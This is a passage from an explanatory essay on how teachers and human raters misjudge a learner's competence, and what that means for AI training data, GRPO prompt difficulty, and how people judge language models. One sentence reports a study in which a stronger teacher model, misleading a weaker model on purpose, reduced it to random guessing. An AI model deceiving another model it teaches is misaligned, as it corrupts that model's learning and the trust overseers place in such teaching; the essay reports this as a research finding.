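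This guarantee disappears if the teacher overlooks a rule the learner considers possible, because giving that rule zero weight makes δ₁ equal to 1 and the formula then divides by zero. Aboody's teachers appear to have made this kind of error, so their failures don't conflict with the theorem. In this model, misjudging how likely a learner is to hold a belief is much safer than failing to think of the belief.

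The harm from errors about the learning rate has no such limit. Devidze and colleagues proved that, for any given size of error, the learner ends up wrong at least half the time in some teaching problems. They also proved that in others, the teacher uses as many examples as a perfectly informed teacher would need for a far more demanding target.

Suppose a learner starts with equal weight on the right rule and one rival, and every example contradicts the rival. A teacher who believes that η is 0.9 expects two examples to cut the rival's weight to 1%, so the teacher stops after two. If η is really 0.2, the rival keeps 64% of its weight, and the learner still picks it 39% of the time. Cutting its weight to 1% would have taken 21 examples. A teacher who believed that η was 0.2 when it was really 0.9 would present 21 examples to a learner who needed only two.

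The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that small errors about learning speed usually ruin teaching. In their tests, Devidze and colleagues found that teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped at the wrong time, and less because it chose the wrong examples. They suggest that teachers check the learner's progress instead of predicting it.

Teachers can adapt to learners when the setting encourages it. In two experiments with 312 adults, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that teachers changed their examples in response to learners' feedback, and that learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't suit what they already knew. The helpdesk experts kept the same style throughout, possibly because learners had to type out a question and send it to a stranger, which discourages asking.

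### When the learner cannot see what matters

A teacher may also assume that the learner notices the same things they do. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied this problem for a learner that watches demonstrations and tries to achieve the same results. In their example, a human driver thinks about what events on the road mean, while a self-driving car has only readings from its cameras and distance sensors.

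They illustrate the danger with a row of five cells worth, from left to right, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point per visit. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells, so an expert would demonstrate that. But if the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, it sees only that the expert passes through the middle and then stays away from it. Going to the left-hand end and moving between the two worst cells matches that observation equally well, so a learner that copies everything it can see may still do as badly as possible.

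With this learner, demonstrating mediocre behaviour is safer than demonstrating the best possible behaviour. If the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner might instead move between the middle cell and the one to its left, but that mistake does far less harm.

Haug and colleagues define a quantity called teaching risk to measure the problem. Let w* list how much each feature of a situation really matters, scaled to length 1, and let A represent what the learner can perceive. The teaching risk is

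ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

The learner cannot detect differences v for which Av = 0. The risk ρ is 0 if none of these hidden differences affects the outcome, and 1 if everything that matters is hidden, as in the row of cells. The researchers proved that when a learner matches a demonstration perfectly as far as it can tell, its true performance differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their actual patterns of behaviour.

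In simulations on 20-by-20 grids, learners' results became more consistent as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the theorem is often too pessimistic. Learners did better when the teacher pointed out hidden features, especially when the teacher chose the feature that would reduce the risk most. Over 100 simulated trials, choosing features this way clearly beat choosing them at random.

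The teacher in this model knows exactly what the learner can perceive, so they can choose a safer demonstration or supply a missing feature. A teacher who wrongly thinks the learner sees everything would have no reason to do either. We can calculate from the model how much can go wrong in that case, but not how often real teachers make this mistake.

The problem may also depend on how people teach. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths compared demonstrations with verbal explanations when teacher and learner perceive different things, and found that the mismatch impaired demonstrations less. Demonstrations can still mislead, though, as in the row of cells, where the learner had only a demonstration to learn from.

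### Language models as teachers

Language models can act as both teacher and learner, which lets researchers change the teacher's assessment of the learner and measure the effect directly. Saha, Hase and Bansal did this in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), where a stronger model explained answers to a weaker one. The teacher could explain only a limited share of the questions, so it had to choose the ones where an explanation would help most.

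In their method, the teacher uses a few examples of the weaker model's behaviour to predict how it would answer each question with and without help, then explains the questions where it predicts the largest improvement. This raised the weaker model's performance when explanations were limited, and explanations tailored to that student worked better than general ones. The weaker model also did better on later questions that came without an explanation.

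These experiments support the view that understanding the learner better improves teaching. They provide less evidence about the effects of honest mistakes. Saha and colleagues did find that a teacher could reduce the weaker model's performance to random guessing, but that teacher was misleading it on purpose.

A teacher who accurately judges a learner's limits may even be right to teach something that isn't quite true. Physics teachers still use Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, although physicists replaced it a century ago. The theoretical model in *Talk at CogSci 2026* (2026) offers an explanation. If learners can revise their beliefs only so far at once, a helpful teacher should choose the examples that bring them closest to the truth, and those may be simplified ones. By the same reasoning, a teacher who overestimates how much a learner can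 absorb may insist on the accurate version and leave the learner further from the truth than the simplification would have.

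## What do the teaching experiments predict for AI training data?

Experiments on teachers can predict something about AI training data only if raters form beliefs about a model's competence, those beliefs are wrong in predictable directions, they change the raters' feedback, and training uses that feedback without correcting for the beliefs. These four premises are unevenly supported. One follows from the training formulas, while another rests on an analogy with people.

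### From teachers to raters

Raters plausibly form a belief about the model, but existing data rarely record it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA. Raters chose the better answer and gave a reason in one or two sentences, but did not say what they thought the models could do. Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers try to infer the beliefs behind people's feedback.

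The predicted directions of error come entirely from experiments on people judging other people, and most of the argument's uncertainty is about whether they carry over to people judging models. If they do, specialists, and raters who have just looked up the answer, will usually overestimate the model, while generalists, and specialists reminded of how rare their expertise is, may underestimate it.

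There is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner. The helpdesk experts wrote differently for people they thought knew more or less, and people do something similar when they train machines. Much earlier research assumed that a trainer's praise or criticism depends only on the behaviour they want to teach. Experiments in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that it also depends on what the learner currently does. A dog owner, for example, may praise a puppy for sitting still for two seconds but ignore the same behaviour a year later. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a useful way to teach, and built a learning algorithm that allows for it. It becomes a problem when the trainer misjudges the learner and the algorithm doesn't allow for feedback that depends on the learner.

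Standard RLHF makes no allowance for the rater's belief about the model's competence, because its formulas have no term for it. Raters often say whether an answer is slightly better or much better, and this detail might help to reveal that belief, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or a loss before training a reward model.

Using several raters per comparison helps only with errors they don't share. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. That removes one person's odd opinion. But if all the raters have the same wrong belief about the model, they will tend to agree, and their label will look reliable.

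### Where the analogy may fail

The helpdesk's laypeople could write back when they didn't understand an explanation. Raters rarely get questions from a model, so a demonstration it cannot use may go unnoticed until after training. Questions might not help much, though, since the helpdesk experts hardly changed their explanations in response to them. Raters who compare answers also see much more of the model's work than those experts saw of the laypeople's. A rater who has read hundreds of a model's answers could therefore judge its competence better than most people judge a stranger's.

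However, a model's answers are harder to interpret than a pupil's homework, because models find different things difficult. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, so human difficulty is a rough guide to model difficulty. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. Models also miss words that most people find. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found the word "loll", while models missed it 98% of the time.

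Questions that are easier for people may not be easier for models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models and five French speakers on French quiz questions. On the topics where models did worst, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert level, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. So a rater who sees a model fail an expert question on such a topic can't assume it would answer a beginner question correctly.

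*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI abilities carry over from one task to another are badly wrong. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image. This unevenness makes the direction of a rater's error harder to predict, without making the rater any more likely to be right. The same person may overestimate a model at counting and underestimate it at physics, so each prediction has to be about one kind of task.

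Many raters may not think of themselves as teachers. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters, "Your job is to evaluate these outputs". A rater can do that without considering what the model will learn from the ratings. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car, and chose this wording to make them think about the learner, so ordinary rating work may produce a smaller effect than their experiment did. People who write demonstrations do have to imagine a reader, but they may picture the customer who asked the question rather than the model that will imitate the answer.

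### What each error should leave in the data

If the argument holds despite these objections, the damage should depend on both the raters' error and the kind of feedback they give. The table shows what we would expect from the teaching experiments and the training formulas.

| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Rater overestimates the model | Misleading: the rater favours ambitious answers that the model cannot reliably repeat. Redundant if the prompt is so hard that both answers fail alike. Trace: exact figures and named sources win even on topics where the model is often wrong. | Misleading: the answer relies on facts or steps that the model lacks. Trace: undefined terms, skipped steps, few warnings to check, and many words to which the untrained model gave a low probability. |
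| Rater underestimates the model | Misleading: the rater favours caution that the model does not need. Redundant if the prompt is so easy that both answers are equally good. Trace: simple or hedged answers win on topics where the model is usually right, and there are many near-ties. | Mostly redundant: the answer spells out what the model would have written anyway. Trace: long, basic explanations to which the untrained model already gave a high probability. |

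The prediction about redundant demonstrations is the safest, because fine-tuning a model on text it would have written anyway barely changes it. The push on each word's score is one minus the word's current probability, so it is 0.02 for a word with a 98% chance and 0.99, about fifty times as strong, for the name of an obscure ruling with a 1% chance. Writers who underestimate the model therefore mostly waste their time, while those who overestimate it can produce demonstrations that push hardest where the model lacks the knowledge.

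At the helpdesk, by contrast, both errors reduced learning. A person who reads a basic explanation has less attention left for something new, while a model only uses computing time. Even so, many elementary demonstrations could teach a model to lecture its users.

The traces are only clues, since each could have another cause. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of general, scientific and programming answers mostly called one answer clearly better, while those working in languages other than English often rated the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been too easy to show differences between the models. Users had written them for ChatGPT before April 2023, when they may have expected little of it in other languages and kept their requests simple. That would be a trace of low expectations, though among users rather than raters. But the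 multilingual raters also came from a different company than the other raters, and they may have been more inclined to hedge.

A preference for exact figures is equally ambiguous, because raters may like exact figures regardless of what they believe about the model. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes raters' beliefs while keeping the answers the same.

### Raters who have seen the right answer

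Raters often know the right answer when they judge, either because the developer supplied it or because they looked it up. Wang and colleagues, for example, encouraged their raters to check facts on the Internet. Research on hindsight bias suggests that raters who know the answer will think the question was easier than it was.

Suppose a user asks when a small town opened its first library. One answer gives the wrong year, 1911, and the other is "I don't know, but you could try the town archive." A rater who has the correct date, 1908, on the screen may think any competent model would have known it, and so see the wrong date as inexcusable and the admission as a failure to answer an easy question. A rater who had searched for the date and couldn't find it would probably think better of the admission.

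The experiments on people suggest, by analogy, that raters with a reference answer will choose honestly uncertain responses less often than raters without one, even when both groups judge the same pairs. This creates a trade-off, because looking up the answer helps raters catch false claims but may also make them worse at judging what the model could reasonably have known.

An automatic marker can penalise honesty in the same way without any belief about the model. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a mathematics answer 1 point if it matches the reference and −1 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.8 on average, so guessing is the better strategy. A rater who treats every departure from the reference as equally bad would also teach a model to guess.

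### How much a badly pitched prompt wastes

Raters who write prompts have to decide how hard to make them, so a wrong belief about the model's competence can also waste effort before anyone compares two answers. A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how quickly this waste grows.

The calculation borrows a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics used in designing tests, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likens to chess ratings. If θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the prompt for that model, the chance of success is

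p = σ(θ − b)

Suppose a rater wants prompts that the model gets right half the time, so they set the difficulty, b, to the ability they believe the model has. If they are right, the model's chance of answering correctly, p, is 0.5. If they underestimate its ability by 2, the prompt is too easy and p rises to 0.88. If they overestimate it by 2, the prompt is too hard and p falls to 0.12.

In this formula, the information that one attempt provides about the model's ability is p(1 − p). It is greatest when success and failure are equally likely, and close to zero when either one is almost certain.

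| Size of the error in the rater's belief | Success rate if too easy | Success rate if too hard | Information, p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | about 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0.018 | 86% |

An error of 1 loses only about a fifth of the information, but with an error of 4, it takes about 14 prompts to provide as much information as one well-pitched prompt. The direction of the error makes no difference.

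The last column matters for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers often use where a computer can check the answers. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and training compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model.

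If eight attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that even at a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups carry no signal, although they take the full computing time to generate.

Theorems about training also support using prompts of middling difficulty. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves that the size of a GRPO update is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of success on the prompt, provided each token's effect is bounded. This upper bound is highest when p is one half, but the model may still learn little from a prompt of middling difficulty. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae,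 Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the expected improvement, which depends on how much success varies and is highest at intermediate difficulty.

Prompts without a reward signal can still affect the model if training penalises it for drifting from its earlier version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on 190 such mathematics problems and found that this penalty dominated the updates, so the problems mainly kept the model from changing.

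### Measuring difficulty instead of guessing it

Where a computer can check answers, developers can measure a prompt's difficulty by letting the model try it. DAPO does this with a step called dynamic sampling. The model tries each prompt several times, and the system discards prompts with all attempts right or all attempts wrong, drawing more until it has a full batch. With several other improvements already in place, adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The share of prompts that the model always got right kept growing during training, so a fixed set of prompts gradually becomes redundant.

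Dynamic sampling measures the model's competence instead of guessing it, but only for choosing prompts. It doesn't detect misleading preferences, and it works only when answers can be checked automatically, which rules out the tenant's question about withholding rent. Its success also doesn't show how often raters misjudge models, because DAPO's prompts came from websites and mathematics competitions, not from raters trying to match the model's level.

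Models don't reliably write suitable prompts for themselves either. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes questions about long documents and keeps only those it answers correctly in some attempts but not all. Qwen3-8B kept 13.1% of its questions, and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept 17.7%. Some of the rejected questions were faulty, for instance because two documents gave conflicting facts.

Trying prompts and then throwing them away takes a lot of compute, so newer methods predict which ones will be useful. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second model to do this and update it as the main model learns. On a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems, five models trained this way matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer training steps. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes related methods, including one that favours prompts with a high p(1 − p).

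However, a success rate of one half may not be the best target. *ReNCE* (2026) reports better results from keeping only prompts that the model failed at least half the time than from dropping only those without a signal. The information formula is symmetric between easy and hard prompts, but the model may learn more from a rare success on a hard prompt than from a rare failure on an easy one.

Measurements of difficulty also go out of date. Gholipour and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on both the prompt and the model, so it changes whenever the model learns. For the same reason, *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes methods that sort prompts in advance and update the list only occasionally. A rater's early impression of a model also goes out of date as the model changes. One method in Gholipour and colleagues' survey assigns more uncertainty to its estimates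 as the model changes, and it needed 83% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling.

Even a recent measurement of a model's competence can be unreliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled a prompt hard if a small model solved it at most one time in ten. With 8 to 16 attempts per prompt, repeated measurements produced lists of hard prompts that overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimate that 90% overlap would require about 242 attempts per prompt. A rater who has seen a dozen answers to similar questions has no more direct evidence than those measurements used, and may also interpret it with bias.

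Mistakes of this kind matter most for hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling, by giving every prompt the same number of attempts, tends to discard the hard ones and confine training to prompts of middling difficulty. It gives hard prompts more attempts instead. At the 2% success rate in the table, a model needs about 56 attempts on average to succeed once. Chakma and colleagues found that some apparently hopeless prompts are worth this effort. Given 128 further attempts at each of 218 prompts excluded because training had recorded no success on them, the model solved 116 at least once. Performance on other prompts that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" also improved during training, at about a third of the rate for those labelled learnable.

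## How well do people judge what a language model can do?

The predictions about raters so far rest on experiments in which people judged other people. Since 2023, researchers have also asked people what AI systems can do and compared their answers with the systems' results. Most participants were members of the public, many recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The forecasting surveys also included AI specialists. None of these studies tested people whom developers had hired to rate answers for training, so the findings apply to raters only if raters form their beliefs in the same way as the users and observers of AI who took part.

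### Judging an answer without being able to check it

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares how confident a model is in an answer with how confident its explanation makes the reader. The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

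The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) · |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If people assign a 90% chance of being correct to each of a hundred answers and only 55 are correct, the error for that bin is 35 points. For all three models, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models.

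People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher for the correct one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The size of the overestimate partly depends on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated the models on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

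A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as it should. But people also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a statement of only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who can't check two answers may therefore think the longer one shows more knowledge than it does.

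Strictly, the participants were judging one answer, not the model's general competence, but they had little to go on besides their impression of that competence. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

This conflicts with one prediction from the experiments on people. Someone who doesn't know an answer usually expects fewer others to know it, which suggests that non-specialist raters will underestimate models. But here, people with little knowledge of the subject overestimated the models. A fluent explanation may convince readers that the model is right even when they don't know the answer, or people may expect more of a computer than of another person.

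### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

There is good evidence that people expect more of a computer, at least in mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests to people on Prolific and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. However, it failed about a fifth of the problems however hard people found them, including those that nearly everyone solved.

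The researchers then asked 911 participants to solve ten problems each and estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. The true chance was close to 80% regardless of how hard people found the problem, and the average estimate was also 80%. But participants overestimated ChatGPT on the problems that people found easiest, giving it a chance of about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it 65%.

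Another 222 participants estimated how a randomly chosen person would do. Their estimates fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. People apparently thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than a person but expected it to struggle with the same problems. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. Participants had just attempted each problem themselves, which may have strengthened the effect by encouraging them to anchor on their own experience.

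The 2023 scores are out of date, and current models would probably solve nearly all of these school problems. On a test like this, projection would now mostly lead people to underestimate models on the hard problems. It can still lead people to overestimate models on tasks that people find easy but models fail at, such as counting the objects in an image.

### What people conclude from one answer

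Projection also changes what people learn from a success or a failure. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 60% and 10%. A tutor sees one attempt by a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| What the tutor sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 11% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 25% |
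| Success on an easy problem | 61% |
| Success on a hard problem | 88% |

A tutor is right to learn most about a student's ability when the student fails an easy problem or solves a hard one. The same reasoning doesn't work for a model that fails easy and hard problems equally often, because its failure on an easy problem is no more informative about its ability than its failure on a hard one.

Participants nevertheless reasoned about ChatGPT as the tutor does. Dreyfuss and Raux showed them one of its answers, then asked them again to estimate its performance on a different, difficult problem. In the fitted trend, a success on a very hard problem raised their estimate by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

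Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such conclusions across many more subjects. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will get the second question right. If b(x) is the belief about question x before seeing the answer to another question x′, and b(x | x′) is the belief afterwards, the change is

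Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such changes on Prolific, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. They told participants that the answers came from a language model, but not which one.

In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their minds at all. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom doesn't change most people's beliefs about whether it can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's beliefs and collected more of those.

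The researchers then tested whether a computer could predict when people would change their minds. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 18,480 examples and tested it on another 492. Given a pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and a pair that hadn't, BERT scored the former higher 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct managed 60%, and GPT-4 managed 64%, though it had seen only ten examples. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the text of the questions.

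BERT's predictions also suggest that failures change beliefs more often than successes do. The average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. Both are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, because the training data contained so many pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the difference is still informative. In one example from the paper, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect people's expectations on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to lower them.

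### How a better model can do worse

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to ask. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of questions of type x that people give to model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. A better model has more 1s, but people may also give it more of the questions it can't answer.

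The researchers illustrate this with two models, one that can do only arithmetic and one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it is right every time. They see the second model handle multivariable calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and give it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects. As a result, the more capable model is right only two-thirds of the time.

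Vafa and colleagues proved that such a reversal is possible for any two models like these, where the stronger one answers everything the weaker one can and neither is always right or always wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. To see whether it might happen in practice, they compared eight real models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. For a user who would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a cautious user who required 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

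The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only a point or two. They come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs, so the ranking could easily change. At the 99% threshold, the formula gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a correct one, so each score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that the model gets wrong. The scores imply that people would be slightly more than 60% confident in the wrong answers of both models. A safer conclusion is that people can't tell from one answer where a model will fail, whether it is weak or strong.

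Seeing a model succeed at one task can mislead people about whether it will succeed at another. People who saw Llama 2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it keep track of players swapping positions in a football match, but it then failed an almost identical puzzle.

### One strange mistake

A single odd error can instead make people underestimate a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey is usually accurate but occasionally misinterprets a question.

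Some misunderstandings are more like ones a person would make than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back is useless, but a distracted person might give it. A recommendation for baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers found pairs of real mistakes that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the stranger ones to 454 others.

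Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of its performance by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the evidence for an effect on later use is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on beliefs.

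A person who makes a bizarre mistake may well be confused about everything else too, but a chatbot can misread one question and answer the next perfectly. Raters who write "stumpers" could also take one bizarre mistake as a sign that a chatbot is generally incompetent, though the Dewey experiment did not test such raters.

### Does practice correct the belief?

Most raters see many answers, so practice might correct their first impressions. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people each made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems in the easy set and 23% in the hard set, while the AI solved 66% in both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard set.

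When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. Practice helped many people, but almost half of those who saw the chatbot version still ended up with the wrong policy after 60 rounds of feedback.

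Human projection can explain why the belief persists. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more able than people, so it must be better at easy ones too. When it fails an easy problem, they can blame bad luck or lower their opinion of its ability at everything, but they never consider that it might be better than people at one kind of problem and worse at the other. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that, in their model, a person who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on using it for only one of the two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

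*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a different experiment. People overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that did well or badly in one area to do the same in others, even after seeing evidence against this. They never formed a full picture of the agent's strengths and weaknesses.

By contrast, Vafa and colleagues found that people treat most pairs of questions as unrelated. The findings are compatible if people generalise widely within what they see as one skill and hardly at all between skills. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this when they say that people expect someone good at mathematics to be good at physics, but not necessarily at literature. A rater's mistaken belief about a model's knowledge of housing law might then extend to employment law without affecting their view of its poetry.

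Unlike these participants, specialist raters can often check an answer, which should help them learn where a model is weak. But many raters never find out whether they judged an answer correctly, which could make those weaknesses harder to learn. Participants in the 60-decision experiment found out after each choice whether it had succeeded.

### How quickly a belief goes out of date

Even an accurate belief about a model may soon be wrong, because developers keep improving the model. Comparing forecasts with results shows whether informed people expect as much improvement as occurs, although these forecasts concern the best available models, not the one a particular rater is working on.

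In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They were even further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. All four results were higher than expected, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single miss would be.

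The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader noted in a comment on the page that the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. That makes the jump look less dramatic, but the score still matched the forecast for 2030.

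The same thing nearly happened the following spring. The panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, already above the public's forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

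Expertise did not prevent this kind of surprise in mathematics either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and 20% by 2030. The public's forecasts were similar. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, that Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this case alone doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, but it fits the pattern of experts being surprised by what models can do.

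However, people don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were often close to the actual results.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
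| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasters saw current scores and predicted only about a year ahead, which probably helped. But the institute's panel also had recent information and still guessed too low. The forecasters' accuracy may also reflect who took the survey. It mainly reached followers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with such expectations will forecast well in a year of rapid progress, though these forecasters guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified.

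Most raters have no reason to follow such scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of difficult questions from many academic fields and reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, so the best score rose by an average of 3 percentage points a month. The later model could use tools, so some of the gain may not come from better knowledge or reasoning. Still, a rater who remembered only the original score would now greatly underestimate the leading models.

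Raters with an up-to-date impression of language models can also overestimate the one they are rating. Developers also train small, cheap models, so someone who uses a leading chatbot at home could easily expect too much of the model they rate at work.

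## How does a belief about competence change a preference?

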